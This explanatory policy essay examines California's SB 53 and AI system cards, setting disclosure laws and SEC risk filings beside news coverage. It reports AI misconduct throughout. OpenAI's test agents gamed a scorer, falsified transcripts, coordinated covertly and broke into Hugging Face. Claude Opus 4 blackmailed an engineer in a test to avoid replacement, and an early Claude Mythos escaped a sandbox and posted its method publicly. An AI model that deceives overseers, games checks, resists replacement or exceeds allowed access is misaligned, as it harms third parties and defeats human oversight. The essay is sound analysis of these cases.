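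These scores appeared in December 2025, a few weeks before SB 53 took effect, so they describe disclosure before the law. They strengthen the case for a mandate, because if voluntary disclosure is shrinking, a law that only keeps system cards as good as they were still leaves the public with more information than it would otherwise have. Comparing this year's cards with last year's would not show that benefit.

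*Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, by Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, describes a similar history in social media. Google began publishing figures on government requests in 2010, and 88 technology companies were publishing such reports by 2021. New voluntary reporting then declined steeply, and X stopped updating its report. The European Union's Digital Services Act later required the largest platforms to report their moderation staff by language. X's report showed that it had more than 2,000 moderators whose main language was English and at most two each for Dutch, Polish and several other languages.

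In that case, the mandate clearly made a reluctant company disclose a new and unflattering fact. It worked because the rules specified the figure that platforms had to report. SB 53 specifies only topics, and lets each developer decide which tests to run and how to express the results. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that avoiding rigid technical requirements leaves room to experiment. This is a reasonable argument against prescribing tests, which go out of date quickly, but a weaker one against requiring companies to report, for example, the number of times they lost control of a model.

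SB 53 also leaves out much of what the index measures. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and xAI are among six companies that earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture, which the act does not require them to disclose. Before SB 53 passed, Bommasani and colleagues compared their 100 indicators with six major government policies and found 57 that none of the policies covered. A developer could therefore comply fully with the act and still score badly on the index.

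Companies fight disclosure laws harder when the laws require information they most want to hide. A separate California statute requires developers of generative AI to reveal what is in their training data, which the index finds they are especially secretive about. In December 2025 xAI sued to block it, calling it an unconstitutional "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). SB 53 may have passed more easily partly because it requires less new information.

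### Breaches and enforcement

The largest change under SB 53 may be that companies are now legally required to follow the safety plans they publish. An early test came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

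Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". He said the law only requires a company to choose a safety plan, be honest about it and follow it. The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing California's laws.

That allegation, whether or not it is correct, shows how the law could indirectly make new information public. OpenAI had published a safety framework for years, but outsiders who thought the company had departed from it could only complain. They can now ask the attorney general to investigate, and an investigation may reveal facts that no published document contained.

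This depends on somebody noticing the breach. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance. The state must rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Employees are best placed to know that a card is misleading, but late amendments narrowed which of them the act protects, according to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

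Anyone can spot a missing card, but a card that leaves out an alarming test result looks just like one whose writers had nothing alarming to report. Enforcement by outsiders should therefore work fairly well against companies that publish nothing but badly against those that publish selectively.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The public now knows a lot about the incident, but almost none of that information came through a disclosure law.

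*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI systems, gives the fullest account of what the agents did. On 8 July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks. In each task an agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Design mistakes made some tasks impossible.

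The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but some discovered that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents ended up using it as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

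Hundreds of agents then cooperated on ways to fool the scorer. They tried to replace the programs they were meant to attack, tamper with the grading and falsify their own transcripts. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and about 700 agents took part.

METR and the companies disagree about why OpenAI's agents broke in. OpenAI had reported that they did so to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, and Hugging Face also thought they were after the answers. METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The difference matters for judging the risk, because a system that studies how people check its work may be harder to supervise than one that looks for the answers.

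The facts came out through several channels:

| What became public | Who revealed it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI | Its own announcement |
| The intruders reached five customer datasets | Hugging Face | Statement on its website |
| About 1,200 agents shared a message board, and about 700 joined the attack | METR | Investigation at OpenAI's invitation |
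| The attack fell below California's reporting threshold | A state official | Legislative hearing, covered by the press |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | California's attorney general | Lawsuit, after OpenAI admitted it to the attorney general's office |

The table includes no statutory incident report because SB 53 did not require one. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the state's Office of Emergency Services, said at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The act requires a report of a break-in only under certain conditions, such as death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. OpenAI also did not have to publish a transparency report on the experimental models, because it had not released them.

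METR's findings make the official's answer look less certain. A model deceiving its own developer can also count as a critical safety incident. Sixteen days after the hearing, METR reported that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. ExploitGym was meant to measure hacking, so the act's exception for tests that provoke deception may not apply. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer rather than its staff, and that METR found only small-scale falsification. The act requires the behaviour to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and a court would have to decide whether it did.

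Even with a report, the public would have learned very little. The state keeps such reports confidential, so the attack might only have added one to the anonymised total due in 2027. According to the text of the act on the legal database Counsel Stack, the Office of Emergency Services may also accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead, if that rule is at least as strict.

OpenAI's voluntary announcement was therefore faster and far more informative than anything SB 53 could have produced. It may have encouraged other companies, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. These cases are evidence against the view that companies publish nothing unless compelled.

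Voluntary disclosure left a lot out. In November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that the company had recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both numbers count the same kind of event, the public had heard about no more than a third of them. Many of the others may have been trivial, but the public has no way to check.

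Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew of or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it. His complaint lists other targets, including foreign government databases of health information. These remain allegations. The front page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53. He seeks penalties including $2,500 for each violation of the unfair competition law.

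The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that attorneys general from 15 states, also dissatisfied with what they had been told, had jointly demanded more openness about the breach. Their demand suggests that the existing duties had not supplied this information.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had once opposed, to models still in training or evaluation. It proposed that developers monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face attack. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, says the governor should have kept to the earlier version (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).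 Changing the definition would bring more incidents to the state's attention, but the public would learn of them only if legislators also changed the confidentiality rules.

### Whether companies disclose the risks that cause harm

Disclosures can contain new information but still cover the wrong dangers. The best evidence on this comes from securities regulation, where disclosure has been compulsory for much longer. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, must describe their material risks in public filings. These are risks that a reasonable investor would probably consider important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold a share. Companies can be held liable for misleading statements in these filings.

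Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, asked whether companies had warned of the kinds of harm their AI systems later caused. They took 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026 from three public databases, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies involved in at least one of these incidents. They sorted the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination, security vulnerabilities and false information.

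An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, did most of the sorting. Its agreement with a human coder was 0.92 on a sample of 100 incidents and 0.89 on passages from the filings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The researchers excluded most incidents because no SEC-registered company was involved. In the remaining 1,901, a company had filed both before and after the incident. For each, they checked whether the company had listed that type of risk before the incident, and whether it listed it in its next regular filing or reported the incident separately.

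In November 2024, for example, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned of that type of risk in its filings, so the researchers counted the incident as covered. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent. Alphabet mentioned no such risk before or afterwards, so the researchers counted that incident as missed.

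Half of the 1,901 incidents, 950, fell into the missed group. For 845 incidents, companies had disclosed the risk type both before and after, and for another 99, only afterwards. In the remaining seven, a company stopped mentioning the risk. Companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7 percent.

Disclosure varied widely by type of harm. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, which include errors, unreliable behaviour and security flaws. They had done so for only four of the 169 social system harms, or 2 percent. These harms include disinformation and surveillance, damage to the information that a society relies on, and the concentration of power.

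Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether this could be luck, since a company that lists many risks will match many incidents even if it chooses the risks carelessly. They shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a given year, repeated this a thousand times, and counted how often the company appeared to have warned of the risk in advance. For system failures, the rate was 54 percent in the shuffled data and 62 percent in the real data. For social harms, it was 29 percent in the shuffled data and 1 percent in the real data. The gap between system failures and social harms also persisted within single companies. Microsoft had warned in advance of the relevant risk for 60 percent of its system failures and none of its social harms.

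The meaning of "material" explains most of this pattern. A car maker whose driving software kills somebody can expect lawsuits, recalls and lost sales, all of which matter to shareholders. Tesla had warned of the relevant risk before 93 percent of its incidents. People whose privacy is violated may also be able to sue or complain to a regulator, and companies disclosed privacy risks fairly often, though in fewer than half of cases. When a chatbot or search engine makes a whole country's news a little less reliable, usually nobody has a claim for damages, so the harm does not become a cost to the company.

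Fraud also fits the explanation, though less obviously, because scams look like a business risk. In this category, 42 percent of incidents were of a type that the company never disclosed. In most of these incidents, someone else misused the company's system, for example to run deepfake advertisements on Facebook. The victims bore the loss, and American law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post.

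The researchers observed disclosures rather than costs, so they could not prove this explanation. A company might have faced a financial risk from a social harm and failed to mention it. Amazon had warned of the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, perhaps because no single AI failure makes much difference to a company that large.

Securities disclosure has improved in one respect. The share of incidents whose risk type the company had not disclosed fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026, even though the SEC declined to write rules specifically for AI. But the new warnings rarely covered social harms. Companies had not disclosed the risk type for 98 of 99 such incidents before 2024 and for 67 of 70 from 2024 on.

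Even for the covered incidents, readers learn less than the word "covered" suggests. Almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. After 88 percent of the covered incidents, the company either left its warning unchanged or revised it without adding anything about that type of risk. Meta added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised.

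Earlier research on cybersecurity suggests that a duty to disclose can make warnings less informative. Allmendinger and colleagues cite studies in which companies that warned of cyberattacks were more likely to suffer a breach later, so the warnings were informative. That link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011 and companies began issuing warnings regardless of their exposure.

Suppose that 80 percent of vulnerable companies issue a warning and only 20 percent of secure ones do. A warning then multiplies the odds that a company is vulnerable by four. If a new rule leads every company to issue the same warning, there are more warnings, but they no longer change the odds, so readers learn nothing from them.

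### How far this carries over to system cards

The percentages do not apply directly to frontier system cards. The sample contains only SEC registrants, so it excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, although OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Many of the incidents involved cars or search engines, which no frontier system card would cover. A system card also describes a particular model and reports its test results, so it should be much more specific than a paragraph of legal warnings.

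Securities law and SB 53 both define which dangers a company must write about. Securities law covers risks that could hurt investors, and SB 53 covers risks of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. Disinformation, surveillance and the concentration of power usually fall outside both definitions because they do a little harm to each of a great many people. The documents required under either law therefore contain very little about them.

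System cards can still be relevant, because databases of past incidents are a poor guide to disasters that have never happened. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may matter more than hundreds of embarrassing chatbot replies. A company can also report a dangerous ability before anybody is hurt, which SB 53 was meant to encourage. The duties therefore supply information about a few extreme risks but almost none about the harms people already encounter.

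Rao and colleagues compared model cards with recorded AI incidents and found that developers and researchers pay little attention to fraud and manipulation, according to a summary by Allmendinger and colleagues. Fraud is also one of the categories in which securities disclosure did worse than expected. In both settings, the people who write the disclosures seldom lose money to scams themselves. The American state laws will probably not close this gap, since most fraud is far from catastrophic.

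Europe's broader definition of systemic risk could close this gap, but the full assessments go to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary or nothing.

### Whether to believe what a company writes about itself

A system card is a company's assessment of its own product, and the company usually gains if readers think the product is safe. Disclosing risks frankly could delay a release, frighten customers or lead to stricter regulation. The temptation to understate risks grows with the danger of the model, because the developer may have more to lose by telling the truth.

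A company can understate a risk without lying by choosing an easy test, stopping testing early, or putting the worst result deep in a long document. The staff who write the card may sincerely believe a reassuring conclusion that rests on thin evidence. Bommasani and colleagues found that social media platforms chose what to put in their transparency reports, so they could include only what favoured them. Outsiders rarely had enough access to check the figures.

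Defenders of letting companies write their own cards reply that companies face penalties for false statements. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk, and the suit against OpenAI shows that a state can also use ordinary consumer law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight while knowing that its safeguards were inadequate. If he wins, other companies will have a strong reason to check such assurances before publishing them.

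Liability works best against statements that somebody can prove false. It does much less about omissions, weak tests and optimistic interpretations, and SB 53 excuses reasonable mistakes made in good faith. Securities filings are a discouraging precedent, because companies can face liability for what they write in them and still disclose mostly in general terms. A lawyer worried about a lawsuit may well recommend a vague sentence that nobody can prove false.

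Outside evaluators are the other safeguard, and METR's investigation shows how much they can contribute. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and reached a different explanation for the attack. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but invited them back twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

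OpenAI also chose the dates that the investigators could examine, and it could remove any non-public information from their report except a general description of the terms. The scope excluded both the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the company's internal investigation. METR had quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times in a private report, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public one. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

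One reader who commented on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to these terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested that legislators might have to force companies to accept this after serious incidents. METR acknowledged that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting researchers in future, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions.

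An evaluator who needs an invitation can correct an honest company's mistakes but offers little protection against a company with something to hide, which can choose not to invite anyone. METR has since urged companies to log all such incidents and open the worst ones to independent investigation, according to The Decoder. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al.) likewise concludes that California needs stronger outside assessment and must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but its auditors will judge whether a company followed its own procedures.

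For now, a prosecutor's subpoena is the most forceful outside check, but it has limits. Bonta's office learned from OpenAI that there had been more than 80 losses of control. The office says the company has refused to give detailed information about all of them, and has mostly handed over blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

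## How disclosures reach the public through the news

Even if a company publishes a candid system card and outside evaluators confirm it, the second premise of the argument for disclosure also requires the information to reach people, and hardly any of them will get it from the card itself. In *System Card*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) noted that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was 120 pages long, nearly three times the length of the previous one. He linked straight to the file because he could find no web page that introduced it. At two minutes a page, the card takes four hours to read. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April 2026, is about twice as long.

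No AI company appears to publish figures on how many people read its cards. Even a million American readers, a very generous guess, would be only about 0.4 percent of the country's adults, and the true number is probably far lower. In *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, Goldman (2025) quoted Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who wants these documents for his own work, describing people like himself as "a minority in the world".

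Nearly everything the public learns from a system card must come through intermediaries such as journalists and campaigners, who decide which findings to mention and how many qualifications to keep. Political scientists have studied how much people learn about recent facts from the news, and who learns the most.

### The knowledge gap hypothesis

Tichenor, Donohue and Olien proposed in 1970 that when the media pay more attention to a subject, everybody learns something, but people with more education learn faster, so the gap between them and people with less education grows. If this "knowledge gap hypothesis" is right, a disclosure law could inform every group and still leave the less educated further behind.

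The usual explanation is that educated people read more easily and are better at picking out and remembering a story's main points. Doris Graber, a political scientist, observed in 2004 that reporters routinely write at an eighth-grade or even twelfth-grade level, while most American adults are uncomfortable reading above a sixth-grade level.

Dozens of studies supported the knowledge gap hypothesis, but most relied on people's reports of how much news they followed and did not examine the news itself, so they could not show that coverage had caused the gap. In *Citizens, Knowledge, and the Information Environment*, Jerit, Barabas and Bolsen (2006) addressed this problem by counting news stories.

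### Forty-one issues in the news

They combined 41 American opinion surveys from 1992 to 2003, with about 45,000 responses. Each survey asked about a surveillance fact, meaning one that people learn from recent news. The subjects included the West Nile virus, a Supreme Court ruling on abortion and several plans for Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. The share of correct answers ranged from 4 percent, on President Bush's drug plan, to 90 percent, on how the West Nile virus spreads.

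The researchers counted the stories containing the correct answer that ran in three news sources during the six weeks before each survey. They used the Associated Press, a news agency that supplies most American newspapers and broadcasters, to represent total coverage, *USA Today* to represent newspapers, and *CBS Evening News* to represent television. The average issue had ten stories from the agency, five in the newspaper and two on television, but some issues had none and one had 39 from the agency.

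Two surveys asked several questions about a single subject, which made it possible to compare the answers. In 1998 the tobacco companies reached a settlement with the American states. Over six weeks the Associated Press ran 28 stories on the billions of dollars the companies would pay, 11 on an advertising ban and only 4 on individuals' right to sue. More than 70 percent of respondents answered correctly about the payments and about the ban, but only 25 percent did so about the right to sue. The same people answered all three questions, so differences between people cannot explain the result, although differences between the questions might.

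Education made no difference to whether people knew about the neglected part of the settlement, the right to sue. A typical person had a 23 percent chance of answering correctly about it, whether they had a high-school diploma or had studied beyond college. On the payments, their chances were 65 and 77 percent, respectively. Knowledge also rose with coverage in questions about Medicare in 1997. A proposal with 25 stories was known to 62 percent of people and one with 11 stories to 47 percent, while 37 percent answered correctly about a proposal with no stories, though some of them must have guessed.

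To compare all 41 issues, the researchers used a model with two levels. Leaving out the random terms, it looks like this:

score = a + b × education + other traits

a = a₀ + a₁ × coverage + a₂ × difficulty

b = b₀ + b₁ × coverage + b₂ × difficulty

A person's score determines the chance of a right answer. The other traits are income, age, sex, race and how closely the person had followed the issue. The coefficient a₁ measures whether coverage raises knowledge in general, and b₁ measures whether it makes education matter more. Tichenor, Donohue and Olien's hypothesis predicts that both are positive. Both were positive for the news agency's stories, even after adjusting for question difficulty.

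The model's predictions are easier to grasp than its coefficients. This table gives the chance of a correct answer at the lowest and highest levels of coverage in the sample:

| Type of coverage | High-school diploma | Study beyond college | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| News agency | 22% → 57% | 29% → 78% | 7 → 21 points |
| Newspaper | 24% → 48% | 32% → 69% | 8 → 21 points |
| Television | 25% → 46% | 36% → 60% | 11 → 14 points |

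More coverage greatly increased knowledge among both highly educated and less educated people. Newspaper stories helped the highly educated most and nearly tripled the knowledge gap between the groups. Television helped the less educated almost as much as the highly educated. Relative to where they started, the less educated gained more from television, with an increase of 84 percent compared with 67 percent.

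Jerit and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from context. *USA Today* explained an issue's background and consequences more often than *CBS Evening News* did. Readers with less schooling may find such explanation the hardest part to absorb, though critics usually regard it as a mark of good journalism.

The contrast between newspapers and television is uncertain. The estimate of b₁ was 0.004 for newspapers and 0.002 for television, and the margin of error for television runs from about −0.004 to 0.008. The researchers report that television has no effect on the gap because that range includes zero, but it also includes the newspaper estimate. With only 41 issues and at most seven television stories on any of them, there is too little data to rule out that television also widens the gap.

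Because the study was not an experiment, it also cannot rule out every other explanation for its results. Editors may give more space to facts that people would have learned anyway, from a doctor or a neighbour. Many of the questions were about public health, and respondents did somewhat better on these than on other subjects. The researchers did test one alternative explanation, that less educated people watch television instead of reading newspapers. In the 11 surveys that asked where people got their news, controlling for news source did not change the results in any important way.

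The main result is encouraging for disclosure, because even facts as dry as a Medicare premium can reach half the population if the news repeats them often enough. But when an issue got no coverage, about 22 percent of people with a high-school diploma answered correctly, and many of them were presumably guessing. A finding in a system card that no journalist reports should be no better known.

### News feeds and chatbots

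The last of these surveys took place in 2003, before Facebook existed. Barabas, Jerit and others returned to the subject in their 2014 study of 335 questions, described earlier, and found no visible gain from heavy coverage of recent policy facts. The two results are hard to reconcile. The 2006 study is probably the better guide on this point because it adjusted for the difficulty of each question, which should remove some of the distortion if journalists write most about complicated policies. However, it covered fewer issues, which is a reason for caution.

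People also have far more control over what they see than they did when three networks dominated evening television. The political scientist Markus Prior argued in 2005 that a wider choice of media increases differences in knowledge, because people who like news can watch it all day while people who prefer entertainment can avoid news altogether. He attributed these differences to interest rather than schooling. Many viewers once learned about politics from television because nothing else was on, which doesn't happen with a personalised feed.

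Social media could still narrow the gap in some cases. A short video about an AI model that tried to blackmail somebody is more like television than like *USA Today*, and it may reach people who would never open a newspaper article on the subject. A chatbot can explain a system card at whatever level the reader asks for. But the reader has to know the card exists before asking about it, and the chatbot may come from the company that wrote the card. We can't estimate the size of either effect from a study of television and newspapers from 1992 to 2003.

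### The blackmail test in the Claude Opus 4 card

The tobacco settlement is a useful guide to what happens when reporters cover a system card. A document contains many facts, but reporters write about only a few of them, and those are the ones the public learns.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and its system card on 22 May 2025. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 four months later, so the law did not prompt the coverage that followed the release. The case still shows how the press treats a long and fairly frank document.

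One test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) made the model an office assistant at a fictional company. Emails said that a newer AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model was instructed to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. It often tried to blackmail the engineer by threatening to reveal the affair, and did so in 84 percent of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and equally committed to the model's values.

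Anthropic wrote that it had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred to send pleas to the people in charge. Anthropic added that such extreme actions were rare and hard to provoke in the finished model, though more common than in earlier ones, and that the model hardly ever tried to hide them. It concluded that its concerns about the model's behaviour did not amount to a major new risk.

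The 84 percent rate comes from one scenario that Anthropic built to bring out the behaviour, while "rare" describes everything else it tried. Either description is misleading without the other.

The headlines left out important conditions of the test. The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* made it sound as if telling the system about its removal was enough to cause blackmail, although the test also needed a secret to exploit and no other way out. Fortune's headline, *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025), didn't indicate that the engineer was fictional. The summary directly below it mentioned a "fictional test", and further down Nolan acknowledged that the scenario was contrived but argued that it still showed a capacity for unethical reasoning.

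Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) is harder to judge because its headline had some support, but for an early version of the model that the public never used. The first finding in the card's assessment of the model's goals was little evidence of systematic deception. However, Anthropic had hired Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for scheming, to examine the early version. Apollo found that it deceived people more than any other leading model Apollo had studied, and advised Anthropic not to release it, even inside the company. Anthropic blamed most of this on a flaw that it later reduced, but it did not have Apollo's results for the finished model.

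The body of the BBC's report kept most of the qualifications, including the invented company, the lack of other options, the preference for ethical pleas and the conclusion about major new risks. It left out the 84 percent figure. It added a useful statement from outside the card, in which an Anthropic researcher said that blackmail appears in all the leading models. Somebody who read the whole article would have come away reasonably well informed about this one test, while somebody who saw only the headline would have learned that a new AI system blackmails people.

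The more serious problem was the findings that the coverage left out. Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter protections than any earlier model because it could not rule out that the model would seriously help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. SB 53 was later written to make this kind of danger public. Goldman's column mentioned the stricter protections but not the reason for them, and the BBC mentioned neither. A regular reader of both could not have answered the first of the five quiz questions proposed earlier, about what a company concluded about biological weapons.

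The two articles also left out prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email for an AI assistant to obey. Anthropic ran about 600 such scenarios on versions of its models that can operate a computer. With safeguards on, Opus 4 scored 89 percent for preventing the attacks, which implies that roughly one in nine succeeded. That number probably matters more than the blackmail to people who let an assistant handle their email.

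### The sandbox escape in the Claude Mythos Preview card

SB 53 had been in force for three months when Anthropic published the card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The act may well have applied, since the company was giving outside partners access to the model. A footnote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) defines catastrophic risk for legal purposes in terms that closely follow the act's. But Anthropic had published long cards before any law required them and would probably have published this one anyway.

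Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos, largely because of the model's hacking ability. It could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and turn them into working attacks with little human help. Anthropic instead offered it to organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix the flaws first.

The card also described an episode with an earlier version of the model. Anthropic had put it in a sandbox, an isolated computer that should have been able to reach only a few online services. A simulated user told it to break out and send a message to the researcher in charge. It reached the wider internet, and the researcher learned of this from an email he received while eating a sandwich in a park. Without being asked, the model then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites.

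The Next Web's *Anthropic's most capable AI escaped its sandbox and emailed a researcher* (2026) continued its headline with "so the company won't release it", wrongly presenting the escape as the reason for the decision. The article itself gave the correct reason and described the model's hacking skills at length, but it never mentioned that the model had been instructed to escape. ForkLog's *Anthropic Restricts Public Access to AI Model Mythos After "Laboratory Escape"* also tied the decision to the escape.

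The model showed that it could break out when told to. Leaving out the instruction makes the episode seem much more alarming, because it suggests that the model might break out unprompted at any time. The unprompted act was the posting, and the *Cybersecurity* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, sensibly put that in its title. One press report the database links to, from Tech News Day, says the model went online "without authorisation".

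Landymore, a writer for the website Futurism, did better in *Anthropic Warns That "Reckless" Claude Mythos Escaped a Sandbox Environment During Testing*, which included both the instruction to escape and the fact that this was an earlier version of the model. He also quoted the footnote about the sandwich, and the website placed it under the headline. He left out the footnote just before it in the roughly 245-page card, where Anthropic explains that the model did not fully escape containment and had no access to its own weights or to Anthropic's internal systems.

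Several other findings got no mention from either The Next Web or Landymore:

- By examining the model's internal activity, Anthropic found signs that it privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 percent of the transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests.
- Before letting staff use the model widely, the company ran a 24-hour safety check. The check missed the most worrying behaviour, which came to light only during later use.
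- Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons to be very low but "not negligible".
- In tests that tried to make the model assist with misuse, the success rate fell by more than half compared with the previous model.

The second finding, a company's admission that its tests had failed to catch the worst problems, deserved its own headline because it affects how far readers can trust a system card. The last finding was good news, but it was overlooked like the others. Three weeks later, in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argued that the attention to hacking had distracted policymakers from a different risk, the possibility of losing control of such systems.

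### Drama and its correction

Critics of relying on the press can cite both cases. A threat to expose an affair and an email to a man in a park make good stories because they have characters and a plot twist, while a precaution about biological weapons is a paragraph of corporate reasoning. If journalists report the first kind of finding and pass over the second, a law that produces better documents may only give them more anecdotes. People would then learn accurate facts but get a poor overall picture.

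Dramatic news is sometimes important too, though. The political scientist John Zaller proposed that the news, like a burglar alarm, need only alert people to serious problems. By that standard, the coverage of Mythos did fairly well. People who read only the headlines could still learn that an AI company had built something it considered too dangerous to sell, and many articles explained that the danger was hacking. Some journalists also questioned the company's motives. The BBC podcast The Global Story's *Mythos* (2026) discussed whether Anthropic was behaving responsibly or seeking publicity, a question no company would raise in its own card.

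The blackmail story is a weaker case for the alarm. It drew attention to a test that Anthropic did not regard as showing a major new risk, while the company's precautions against weapons of mass destruction got almost no attention. The story still had value, because people learned from it that AI agents sometimes break rules to reach a goal. A year later, OpenAI's agents did so on a large scale at Hugging Face.

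Defenders of the present system reply, with some justification, that specialists read the whole card and correct the record. Understanding AI's newsletter article *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* opened with the same sandwich and the same email, but immediately explained that researchers had asked the model to try to escape. *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, which is billed as covering 303 pages of Anthropic's documents in 21 minutes, pointed out details that were easy to overlook, including a technical error in training. In about 8 percent of the episodes in one phase, the system that graded the model could see the model's private reasoning. A model graded this way may learn to keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, and reading that reasoning is one of the main ways researchers check for bad intentions.

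Specialists can exaggerate as well. The same piece corrects news coverage, but it opens with the claim that Anthropic's AI can break into almost any computer on Earth, and later suggests that the AI could probably get out of any software container. Outside testers, whose results appear in the card, had found that an early version could not find a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox and failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment.

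The greater difficulty for specialist writing is reaching a wide audience. A reader of *How scary is Claude Mythos?* called it one of the few articles about AI that could be shared with friends, so such writing does sometimes reach people outside the field. But the comment appeared on a forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members have worried about AI for years. People who seek out a newsletter on language models are likely to be well educated and already interested, and Prior's argument suggests that the gap between them and everybody else will grow. Specialists probably do the most good indirectly, when a journalist or a legislator's aide reads them before writing something that more people will see.

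Official corrections reach even fewer people. Anthropic fixed some wrong test results in the Opus 4 card in September 2025, more than three months after publication, and recorded the change at the front of the file. The day after publishing the Mythos card, it removed a quotation that it had credited to the wrong model and amended an outside group's findings. Such notes are good practice, but someone who had read about either card in the news would have had no reason to look for them.

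Coverage can also affect what companies write. Goldman reported a social media backlash against Anthropic for revealing how Opus 4 behaved in its tests, and feared that other companies would disclose less to avoid the same reaction. A legal duty to disclose reduces this risk, because a large developer can no longer avoid bad headlines by publishing nothing when it releases a frontier model. However, it can still describe an embarrassing test so blandly that reporters overlook it.

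## Whether ordinary readers understand AI risk documents

People who come across a finding from a system card may not understand it, and in that case the third premise fails. Intermediaries such as local reporters and legislators' aides may not understand it either, since they may have no more technical training than anyone else. Researchers have tested how well people understand short documents about AI and about public policy, but real system cards are much longer and harder than the documents in those experiments.

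### Length and reading level

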